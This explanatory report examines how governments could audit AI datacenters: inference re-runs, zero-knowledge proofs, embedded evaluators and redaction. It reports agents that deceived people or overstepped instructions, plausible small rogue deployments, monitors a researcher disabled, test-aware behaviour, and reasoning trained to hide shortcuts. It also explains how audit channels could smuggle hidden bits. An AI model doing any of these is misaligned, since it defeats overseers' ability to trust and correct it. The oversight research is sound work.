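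A major update to Nvidia's software libraries shifted the model's internal values by 1–5%. Adding other requests to the batch usually changed the result for the first request, but the content of those other requests never made a difference. The company therefore needs to log very little extra to allow an exact re-run. It has to record its setup, most of which rarely changes, and one whole number, the batch size, for each pass through the model.

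The auditors might not need the same type of chip. Cankaya also built an emulator, a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces every rounding step of an Nvidia chip. It exactly predicted the results of four types of Nvidia chip. Most of the tests covered single blocks of a small model with about four billion weights, though one covered a complete pass through its 36 layers. The emulator would probably be too slow to re-run large samples, but it could help settle a dispute over a few suspicious results.

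### Exact matches and close matches

A company could also use deterministic software written so that batch size doesn't affect the result. It would then have less to record, but the software may run more slowly. According to Cankaya, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab lost about 20% of its speed with this approach in 2025, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported minimal losses for its V4 models in 2026. If DeepSeek's result holds up elsewhere, companies will have much less reason to object that exact checks slow their work.

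Other methods accept small differences and try to distinguish them from cheating. In *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025), the company saves compact fingerprints of the model's internal numbers while the model generates text. A checker then recomputes the numbers and tests whether they match the fingerprints closely enough. In the paper's experiments, the method caught every change to the model, the prompt or the number format and raised no false alarms, even when the checker used a different type of GPU. Checking also takes much less GPU time than generating the text, because the checker already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once.

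A method that raised no false alarms in 1,000 tests could still plausibly have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.3%, by the same arithmetic as in the sampling table. At that rate, 3,000 samples from an honest company would produce about nine false alarms. A government would therefore want to see a very large number of re-runs of honestly logged work before it punished anyone over a single mismatch.

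DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) checks the tokens themselves. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software uses random numbers to choose one. If the company records the seed used to generate those numbers, a checker can repeat the choice. Rounding differences should change it only when two tokens are nearly tied, so frequent or large disagreements suggest a different model or altered settings. A company can't cheat just by matching the most likely token each time. *Fides*, which contains its own version of the method, includes a test confirming that DiFR responds to the full set of probabilities. Amodo Design is using DiFR in its pilot.

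If auditors accept close matches, a company can exploit that tolerance. Where two tokens are nearly tied, it could choose between them to encode a hidden message. It could also add secret requests to a batch and blame the changed rounding on noise. Statistical methods can limit how much a company hides this way, but Cankaya points out that they can't reduce it to zero. An auditor with an exact record of the setup can use even the rounding errors as evidence, because an extra request in the batch would usually change them.

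A close match is probably enough for a home government's auditor who wants to know how a company divides its compute, since a few hidden bits per answer won't conceal a large training run. A treaty partner's auditor has more reason to insist on exact matches, because a state could use the permitted differences to send out valuable results or hide extra work over many months.

### Checking training is much harder than checking inference

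Re-running inference takes far less compute than re-running experiments or training. In the example log, the customer entry E-5530 used 320 chip-hours to process 40 million tokens. A request of 1,000 tokens therefore took about 29 seconds of one chip's time, and a 72-chip rack could repeat 300 such requests in about two minutes. Repeating 300 ten-minute stretches of experiment R-1041 would take the same rack 15 days. Repeating a single ten-minute stretch of the training run on all 20,000 chips would take it nearly two days.

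The auditors could re-run shorter stretches, but then the company would have to save the model more often. Saving a checkpoint every ten minutes would produce 1,440 over a ten-day run. If the model has a trillion weights, each checkpoint takes up at least a terabyte, and usually several times that, because the training software also keeps running averages for every weight. Saving one every minute would take at least 14 petabytes over the same run. With deterministic software, the company could save the full model every few hours, keep only hashes of the checkpoints in between, and regenerate those checkpoints when the auditors asked for them. This would take less storage, but the company would have to use chip time for every sample.

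Exact matches are also harder to get for training, because thousands of chips add their results together at every step, and a small cluster in the isolated room has to reproduce the order in which a much larger one added them. Cankaya's experiments covered only inference, but they suggest that some ways of dividing the work won't cause trouble. Spreading a model's layers over one, two or four chips didn't change the numbers. But the number of chips sharing the arithmetic within a layer was one of the conditions that had to stay fixed.

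When auditors check an answer, they also need to confirm that an approved model produced it from the declared prompt. For a training run, they have to follow the chain of checkpoints from first to last. If they tested only the middle, the company could start the logged run from a model it had secretly trained on hidden chips, and every sampled stretch would still match. The first checkpoint should therefore contain either random starting weights generated from a known seed or a model the auditors have already checked. If a rule caps the size of the run, the auditors must also add up the compute for the whole chain, including any earlier models it builds on.

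Taps are also easier to arrange for inference than for training. According to the low-trust design, a few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, with taps on the few links that carry prompts and answers. Training needs either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster links inside it.

### Why Plan A would begin with inference

Plan A would verify inference first and training later. This order suits the treaty in the scenario, because inference checks would allow datacenters to keep working while training is paused. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools aren't ready, so a treaty that paused training today would probably require countries to shut datacenters down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Reliable inference checks would let those countries restart the datacenters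 and serve customers.

Companies may also install much of the equipment for commercial reasons before any government requires it. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* were particularly interested in proving which version of a model is running, and the workshop's report describes this as feasible with current methods and useful to companies. Customers want to know that they are getting the model they pay for, and developers want to detect tampering by their own staff.

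Even imperfect checks can hinder secret training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a company that uses its monitored chips to generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successes and failures. The company would have to smuggle these attempts out past the taps. The essay estimates that re-running outputs would probably make this infeasible with current algorithms if it cut the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%. Wiping the machines' memory every few minutes would probably also be enough. Finding new algorithms to get around either measure might take at least a year, unless AI was rapidly speeding up the research. This is a guess, and the exception matters because AI already does a growing share of AI research.

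Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting all or most of the technical and political effort into verifying inference. Lui doesn't call inference checks useless, or urge researchers to tackle training verification directly. Inference-only checks could support a coordinated global pause on training. Checking training is arguably harder, but it would let some training continue within agreed limits, such as a cap on the computing used.

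The warning is especially relevant to a campus like Abilene. Most of the rules that a home government might introduce first, such as a cap on research compute, allow training to continue. Auditors who could verify only inference could confirm the hours that a company spent serving customers, but they would have to take its word for the rest, which is what the rule covers. Negotiators with only inference checks might also end up choosing between a complete pause and no agreement.

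Inference-only checks would also miss a company that ran an approved model on monitored chips, had it write millions of worked solutions for an apparent customer, and used them to train a new model elsewhere. Every re-run would match, because the company did run the approved model. The distinction between inference and training may also fade if future models keep adjusting their weights while they serve customers. It makes sense to install inference checks first because they are cheaper and closer to ready, but work on training checks should start now because it will take longer.

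### Proving a computation without revealing it

All these re-runs require the company to put its code, model and data into a room with machines that the auditors trust. The company could avoid that with a zero-knowledge proof, which is data that lets a checker confirm that a computation was correct without seeing the company's secrets. Roughly, the company's software turns every step of the computation into equations, and the checker tests them at random points. If one step is wrong, the equations fail at almost every point, so a few tests are enough.

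In the low-trust design, such proofs could replace the isolated room if they become practical. Until recently, they were much too slow. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best methods for language models were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

In November 2026, Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, a prototype that sharply reduced the computation needed to prove that a given model produced a reply. A company using it first commits to the model's weights, and can then attach to each reply a proof that those weights produced it, without revealing them. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists checking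 compliance with limits on the pace of AI as a possible use.

FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens per second on one H100, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). That takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*), while FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

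A 72-fold overhead would be prohibitive if a company had to prove every reply, but auditors need proofs for only a sample. If 0.1% of the logged requests were false, a sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Proving that many requests of 1,024 tokens each would take one H100 less than eight hours, and the proofs would fill about 56 gigabytes. Checking one proof takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, so a 24-core machine with enough memory could check them all in under an hour. The commitment to the weights takes another 39 minutes but covers about 16 million requests. For a model of this size, the computing required is no longer a good reason to rule out zero-knowledge proofs.

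Auditors would face other obstacles. AI agents often read far more than 1,024 tokens at a time, and proving replies from the largest commercial models may take much more computation than proving Maverick's. To prove a reply weeks later, the company must still be able to reproduce the original numbers, so zero-knowledge proofs don't remove the need for deterministic computation. FlashProve hides the weights but not the prompt or the reply, which the customer already knows. A government auditor would need a version that hid all three to avoid seeing customers' conversations.

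FlashProve doesn't cover training, where the weights change at every step and a one-off commitment to them would soon be out of date. A valid proof also doesn't show that the chips did nothing else that day.

The software also needs checking. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound, meaning that a company can't feasibly produce a valid proof of a false claim. They also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, which agreed with the fast checker on every test. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the written description, the Lean version and the running code all match. Someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to check this. A government that planned to rely on the proofs would want its own experts to do it.

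## What auditors must see to judge whether the work is safe

Even if the March training run on 20,000 chips passes every check of the log, the auditors don't know whether the resulting model can break into a hospital's network, whether it deceives the engineers who use it, or whether a thief could copy it. To find out, they have to examine the model and the company that trained it.

### From safety questions to access

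The table lists five questions that government auditors would probably ask, with the evidence and access each one requires.

| Safety question | Useful evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have dangerous capabilities? | Tests of what it can do, with its usual tools | The model, including a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests |
| How does it behave when the company uses it internally? | Random samples of real work, monitor alerts, past incidents | Transcripts with the model's reasoning, incident reports, staff |
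| Are the safeguards switched on, and do they work? | A list of unmonitored workloads, attempts to get past the monitors | Monitoring entries and settings, permission to attack the safeguards |
| Could someone steal or alter the model? | Where copies of the weights are, who can open them, results of trial break-ins | Storage and login records, security staff |
| What is an experiment for? | The code and data, the request that started it, later uses of the result | Training code, linked log entries, the researchers |

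To test for dangerous capabilities, the auditors might put a copy of a hospital's software on an isolated network and see whether the model can break in. If the model refused, they would learn nothing about its ability, and someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. The auditors therefore need a version that doesn't refuse. They also need the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent. A weaker model with a better harness could outperform a stronger one, according to Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

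Auditors have to test early. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, gives three reasons why this is inadequate. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research argues that testing final versions could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026, because the problem arose in development, long before the final version.

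The activity log helps auditors decide when to start testing a model. In the example log, entry I-0088 records an engineer's agent running a preview of Model 6 on 12 March. An auditor who first saw the preview in the internal entries would know to start testing it, perhaps months before any customer could use it.

With access to the weights, auditors can study the numbers inside the model as it works. These sometimes contain information missing from the model's written answers, such as signs that it has recognised a test. Auditors can do this on the company's machines without taking a copy of the weights. The training code shows which behaviour the company rewarded, and a model rewarded for finishing tasks by any means may keep doing so in real work.

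Documents and tests reveal only what somebody thought to record or try. Incident reports help if they include near misses, such as an agent a monitor stopped just in time. Private interviews can point auditors to problems they would not have thought to look for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). An engineer may speak more freely if no manager is in the room and the law protects people who report problems.

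Auditors also have to decide which harms to look for. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors on a campus could investigate the first three, but they would be badly placed to study addiction, which shows up among a company's users rather than in its datacenters.

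Brundage and colleagues also warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from tests of one part. For example, a model might pass every behaviour test at a company where hundreds of people could copy its weights. Or the safeguards might work on the service customers use but not cover the agents that write the company's own code.

Auditors can start from what the company says about its own safety. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. If the company claims that its monitors cover every internal agent, auditors on a campus can check the claim against the links in the monitoring entries. This gives a clear result, but the company decides which claims to make, so auditors should be free to add their own questions.

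### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same model may deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear:

| Level | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Findings mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Best current practice; recommended baseline for frontier AI |
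| AAL-2 | A broader judgement of the company's risks, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Recommended near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | A fuller assessment that takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Findings that rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A resident auditor from the home government who could test the models, read transcripts and interview staff in private would reach roughly AAL-2 on most safety questions. The same auditor could be more confident about what the chips did, because the chip count, network taps and re-runs don't depend on the company's word. It would therefore make sense to give each finding its own level. If a report used a single level, readers might assume that the auditors had checked the model's behaviour as rigorously as the chip-hours.

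A treaty partner's auditor must consider that both the company and its government may lie, so it would need something like AAL-4. But a safety judgement requires training code, transcripts and weights, which the inspected state would be least willing to show a rival's auditor. For some time, foreign auditors will probably have to stick to questions about compute and leave most judgements about the models to auditors the company's government trusts.

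Resident auditors have an advantage at every level because safety findings go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. A finding about Model 5, for example, might lapse when the company retrained the model, connected it to new tools or removed a monitor. A visiting team might not hear of the change for months. A resident auditor could see the retraining in the log within hours and decide whether to repeat the tests.

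### METR's study of four companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. For the report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. It tested the models on benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, and collected accounts of incidents from public documents and private reports by the companies.

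METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were weaker at strategy and stealth. When a task was hard, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish it or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious step to gain long-term power.

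METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

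On a campus, a rogue deployment would use unapproved chip-hours, so auditors might first notice it as unexplained compute. But 16 chips running for two weeks use only 5,376 chip-hours, less than 1% of the unexplained total in the earlier account for three companies. For a deployment that small, transcripts and monitoring records would be much more useful than the chip count.

As part of the same work, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. Playing a misbehaving AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still thought current models would find this very hard, because the monitors read a model's reasoning, and would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had read the researcher's notes. An auditor who had seen only a document describing the monitors could not have learned how easily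 the researcher beat them or how hard it would be for current models.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026), an account from inside METR, describes serious limits on the process. The team had to write its questions in advance and show that each was obviously connected to the risk of models acting against human wishes. It could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, though it could ask whether a model reasoned in internal numbers instead of English. All four companies answered that theirs did not. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had provided.

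Cotra's main complaint is that this left no room to discover problems nobody had thought of. Once METR could talk to more of its peers, they raised many new considerations. A resident auditor could instead read the log and some transcripts first, then ask about whatever looked strange. This is probably the greatest advantage of working on the campus over sending a questionnaire.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

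In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees what it called employee-like access. They received company laptops, office space, and access to internal tools at about the level of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some safety-relevant information because it could help malicious actors or competitors, but that outside evaluators can examine this information and report their conclusions.

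Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architectures (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may tell the public whether it considers the redactions justified, but it cannot overrule them because, as EconoTimes points out, Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories.

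Two months before the announcement, METR had begun another study at Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

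METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, which gave 1.9 times the earlier rate. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

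The redaction terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were wider than those Anthropic announced in October. The company could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning. METR also found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes its absence more serious.

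METR's two reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports show what private access adds. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the report had not established it. Anthropic had surveyed too few staff, asked questions that were too coarse, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

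The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered Anthropic's August report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the report, which was less certain than the public one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. If a government rule took effect at a factor of two, auditors would need the private figures and the data behind them.

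### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September 2026. In November the company signed agreements with four outside organisations, each with its own subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

| Assessor | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, researchers |
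| METR | How did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and did the existing tests miss anything? | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts, monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating? | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
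| Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models | What can a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Model internals |

The arrangements differ in what the public will learn. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

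Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of a six-week stay that was to begin in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. This is a large gap, because examining internally used models is one of the main reasons to have evaluators inside a company. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

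Critics have made the same point about the whole programme. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. The approved list is a serious weakness for an audit, since an employee with something awkward to report may not want the company to know about the conversation.

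These pilots have not produced findings to show whether the access is sufficient. Transluce's six-week pilot runs into January 2027, and Apollo Research's lasts four months. Their terms are still useful to anyone drafting rules for a campus. Government auditors should be able to choose whom they interview, and to examine internal models and report on them at least to their own government. They should also be able to put every refusal on record. They could do this without publishing a company's secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary or redacted report, and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

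### Deciding what an experiment is for

If a rule limits research that makes models more capable, auditors have to judge the purpose and likely effects of experiments. Under Dean and Larsen's broad definition, any such effect counts, but nobody can always predict whether an experiment will have one. Suppose a team studies why a model cheats on programming tasks and finds a way to make it admit failure. The model becomes more honest, which improves safety, but it may also become a better programmer because it keeps working on problems where it used to cheat.

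The log entry alone would rarely show whether an experiment was safety or capabilities research, since the training script and web text listed in R-1041 could be used for either. The linked transcript and the team's written plan would help, especially if the team had committed to the plan before the experiment. The best evidence may come months later, when auditors can see whether the company used the result to train its next model. Auditors should therefore be able to reclassify an experiment after the two-week report is sent.

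Dean and Larsen argue that the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't use its exempt compute in ways that greatly advance capabilities. This makes the auditors' task more manageable, because they can compare the training code of each new model with the methods developed in exempt projects. If an important improvement came from a project labelled as safety research, they can count that project's chip-hours as capabilities work and examine the team's other projects more closely.

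A company may mislabel work without anyone intending to lie. If safety projects get chips more easily, researchers have a reason to describe their work as safety research, and managers have a reason to believe them. Dean and Larsen therefore want the company to state in its report that it has not put capabilities work in the exempt category.

Auditors should also say how much of the result depends on judgement. Suppose a company used 10 million chip-hours for R&D in March. Two reviewers, working separately, agree that 7.5 million went to capabilities research and 1 million did not, but they disagree about the other 1.5 million. The capabilities share is then between 75% and 90%. If the limit is 95%, the company has complied whichever reviewer is right. If the limit is 80%, the result depends on the disputed projects, and the auditors should spend their time on those. A government can avoid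 some of these disputes by setting rules that don't depend on small differences.

### Trusting a model's reasoning and test results

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Auditors can read this text in the transcripts, and it may reveal a plan to cheat that is hidden in the final answer. METR's May study gave some grounds for relying on this text, because it found that the most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitors that read the reasoning were likely to work. Part of this evidence came from the companies, which told METR that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

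A company can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. If training penalises the model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. An auditor who read only the reasoning would then wrongly conclude that the model's behaviour had improved.

Auditors could re-run the session exactly and confirm that the model wrote every word of its reasoning, but the reasoning might still leave out what the model was doing. They would need the training code and the run's records to find out whether the company had rewarded or penalised anything in the reasoning. On a campus, the R&D entries identify the code for each training run, so auditors could search it for such penalties. They should also compare the reasoning with what the agent did, such as the files it changed and the commands it ran. If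 an agent deleted a failing test without mentioning it in its reasoning, the auditors would have reason to distrust the rest of its reasoning.

Test results have a similar weakness, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Joint work by Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. This makes good scores less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that a model with such scores behaves worse outside tests.

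Auditors should therefore give more weight to success on a capability test than to failure. If a model breaks into the copy of the hospital's network, it clearly has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, it may have recognised the test and held back, or the testers may have given it poor tools. Further training on the task, better tools or a study of the model's internals could help distinguish these cases. Auditors should be just as cautious with behaviour tests. In its May study, METR gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave and to artificial demonstrations of misconduct, and relied more on real incidents.

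Resident auditors have an advantage here because they can use the log to find transcripts of real work. An agent fixing the company's software has less reason to think it is being tested, and the auditors can choose sessions after the work is finished. If they examined 3,000 random internal sessions and found no serious misconduct, they could be about 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than 0.1% of sessions, provided they would have recognised it. At a company with a million sessions a day, that still allows up to 1,000 serious cases a day. Random sampling can reveal common misbehaviour, but to find rare cases the auditors also need monitors that check every session and employees who report what the monitors miss.

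## Keeping rival companies' secrets apart

To judge whether a company's work is safe, auditors read its training code, its agents' transcripts and its plans for the next model. On a campus shared by three competitors, one audit office could hold all of this for each of them, along with their customers' private conversations. A leak from company A to company B might never be discovered, because B could say that its own researchers had the same idea.

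The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* proposed shared research campuses, each with several companies' datacenters, where American and Chinese auditors make sure that every company logs its work. The plan mostly avoids the problem of keeping rival companies' secrets apart, because almost all the research is then open to the public and the companies have few secrets left to keep from each other. A government that wants auditors without making the research public has to limit what the auditors can see, remember and pass on.

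### Who fears what

| Party | What it could lose | Whom it fears |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Training methods, model weights, plans for chips and products | Rivals, through shared auditors or auditors who change jobs |
| Their customers | Business documents, medical records, private conversations | Thieves, competitors, the AI company and governments |
| Host government | Its country's lead in AI, details of military work | The treaty partner's auditors and devices |
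| Treaty partner's government | Proof that the other side is complying, secrets of its own datacenters | A host that hides violations behind secrecy rules, and foreign auditors at home |

Nvidia and Palantir are among the companies that have restricted their use of advanced AI models for fear of exposing intellectual property, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Such customers would want to know whether government auditors could read their prompts too. In the United States, they might have constitutional grounds to object. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, examines the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the First, which protects speech. Lu finds significant concerns if monitoring requires access to customers' encrypted data or forces providers to build ways to decrypt it.

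A treaty partner's government wants its auditors to see as much as possible abroad, but it will have to accept the same rules at its own sites.

### Limiting what auditors take away

The simplest safeguard is a separate team for each company. Company A's team would never open B's log, and it would have its own office, computers and passwords. But no team would see both sides of a deal between two companies, such as the rental that moved 500,000 chip-hours from C's account to A's in the earlier example. A small joint desk could handle these cases if it received only chip numbers, hours and company names.

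The joint desk could also check whether B's researchers were using A's model. B's team would hash the API keys that B's researchers use for outside services, A's team would hash its customers' keys, and the desk would look for matches. A match would show that B had an account with A, but not what B asked. The keys are long and random, so nobody could work them out from the hashes.

Separation is also hard on the auditors. During METR's first test inside Anthropic, only one METR employee knew how it was going. Cotra reports that this person had to hide their reactions in meetings with a manager for three weeks. A lone auditor also can't ask a colleague whether a strange result matters, so at least two or three auditors should be assigned to each company.

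Auditors could read code and research plans in a room on the company's premises, using the company's screens. They couldn't bring phones in or take notes out. They would need their own device to check that each file's hash matches the log, since the company could otherwise show them a different file. The work would be slow, and auditors could still remember what they read, which matters because a valuable idea may fit in one sentence. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* expects algorithms to leak mainly through people who go in and out. In its most closed version, researchers and auditors therefore can't leave the site.

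Isolated machines can check a company's data and release only a pass or a fail, so nobody reads the material or remembers it afterward. This works for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a re-run matches the log, but it won't reveal a worrying experiment that nobody thought to ask about.

Another safeguard is a limit on outgoing data, which Plan A would set at about one megabyte per second for a research site. At that rate, the one-terabyte model from the earlier example would take about 12 days to leave using the whole connection, or about three years using 1% of it. A one-megabyte training script could leave in a second. The limit therefore needs other checks to protect the weights, and it barely protects algorithms.

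Auditors can publish their conclusions in a redacted report without revealing all their evidence. Under filtered transparency, Plan A's middle setting, both governments must approve each report before it leaves, so either can block an embarrassing finding. Auditors could make abuse easier to spot by marking each redaction with its length, who requested it and a reason from a fixed list. The reasons would have to be fairly vague, because a label such as "new memory design" would reveal much of what a rival wanted to know.

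Finally, an auditor who has read A's code could take a job at B the next month. A cooling-off period of, say, a year would prevent this. Much of what the auditor remembered would be out of date by then, although B might still like to know which expensive experiments had failed. The cooling-off period would also shrink the pool of recruits, since few people can do this work and fewer will accept a ban on their most likely next job. The government may have to pay former auditors during the ban.

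### One check, from request to verdict

Suppose company A's team picks 300 samples of the company's logged work to re-run in the isolated room. The company supplies the code, data and checkpoints, perhaps many terabytes. In the results from all three clusters, the same 298 samples match and the same two don't.

At six o'clock, the room sends out 300 results, each a pass or a fail. They contain at most 300 bits, or about 38 bytes. A sabotaged room could try to send a message by failing good samples, but each failure starts an investigation. If the company and the auditors tolerate no more than two failures per round, the number of possible results is

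1 + 300 + 44,850 = 45,151

for no failures, one failure and two failures. By choosing among them, the room could send about 15.5 bits, or roughly two letters of text. The fixed hour also matters. If the room could send its results at any second of the day, it could use the timing to send another 16 bits.

Even one bit can be valuable if it answers the right question, such as whether company A's next model uses a particular design. But a spy would first have to get a program that could find the answer into the room.

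The team now investigates the two failures. One sample failed because the company had recorded the wrong software version. It passes when the machines repeat it with the right version, and that result adds one bit. The other sample comes from an entry logged as 500 chip-hours of customer work, but the logged model doesn't produce the recorded text. Two auditors go to the reading room and discover that the chips were running an unreleased model to write training data.

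They send out a form with the entry's number, one of eight types of error and the number of chip-hours to reclassify. In a log of about a million entries, the entry number takes 20 bits. The type of error takes three, and a figure of up to about a million chip-hours takes another 20. The official record of what left the room is therefore

300 + 1 + 43 = 344 bits

or 43 bytes. But the two auditors also know how A makes its training data. If they later wrote a page of 2,000 characters from memory, it would contain 16,000 bits, more than 40 times as much as the official record.

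It makes sense to send people in to check the log only after the machines find a mismatch. But to judge safety, auditors have to read code and transcripts to notice what the machines would miss. These auditors will know the most secrets, so cooling-off periods matter most for them.

### Conversations the company has promised not to keep

Some customers pay for zero data retention, which means the company doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the company would leave the transcript out of these customers' log entries and out of the entries for any monitor that checked their conversations. It would still fill in the rest of each entry, including the time, the model and the number of tokens.

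Auditors could still test whether the chip-hours were reasonable for that model and number of tokens. But they couldn't re-run the request without the prompt, and they couldn't tell whether the supposed customer was doing AI research for the company, or whether the model had helped someone plan an attack. The network taps would have hashed the traffic, but nobody could check the hashes once the company had deleted the original data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on companies being able to produce that data later, so its checks conflict with zero retention.

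Company A logged 31.2 million chip-hours in the earlier two-week account. If 5% of those served zero-retention customers, auditors could not re-run 1.56 million chip-hours of work, more than twice the unexplained compute of the whole campus. A dishonest company might therefore label secret work as zero-retention traffic.

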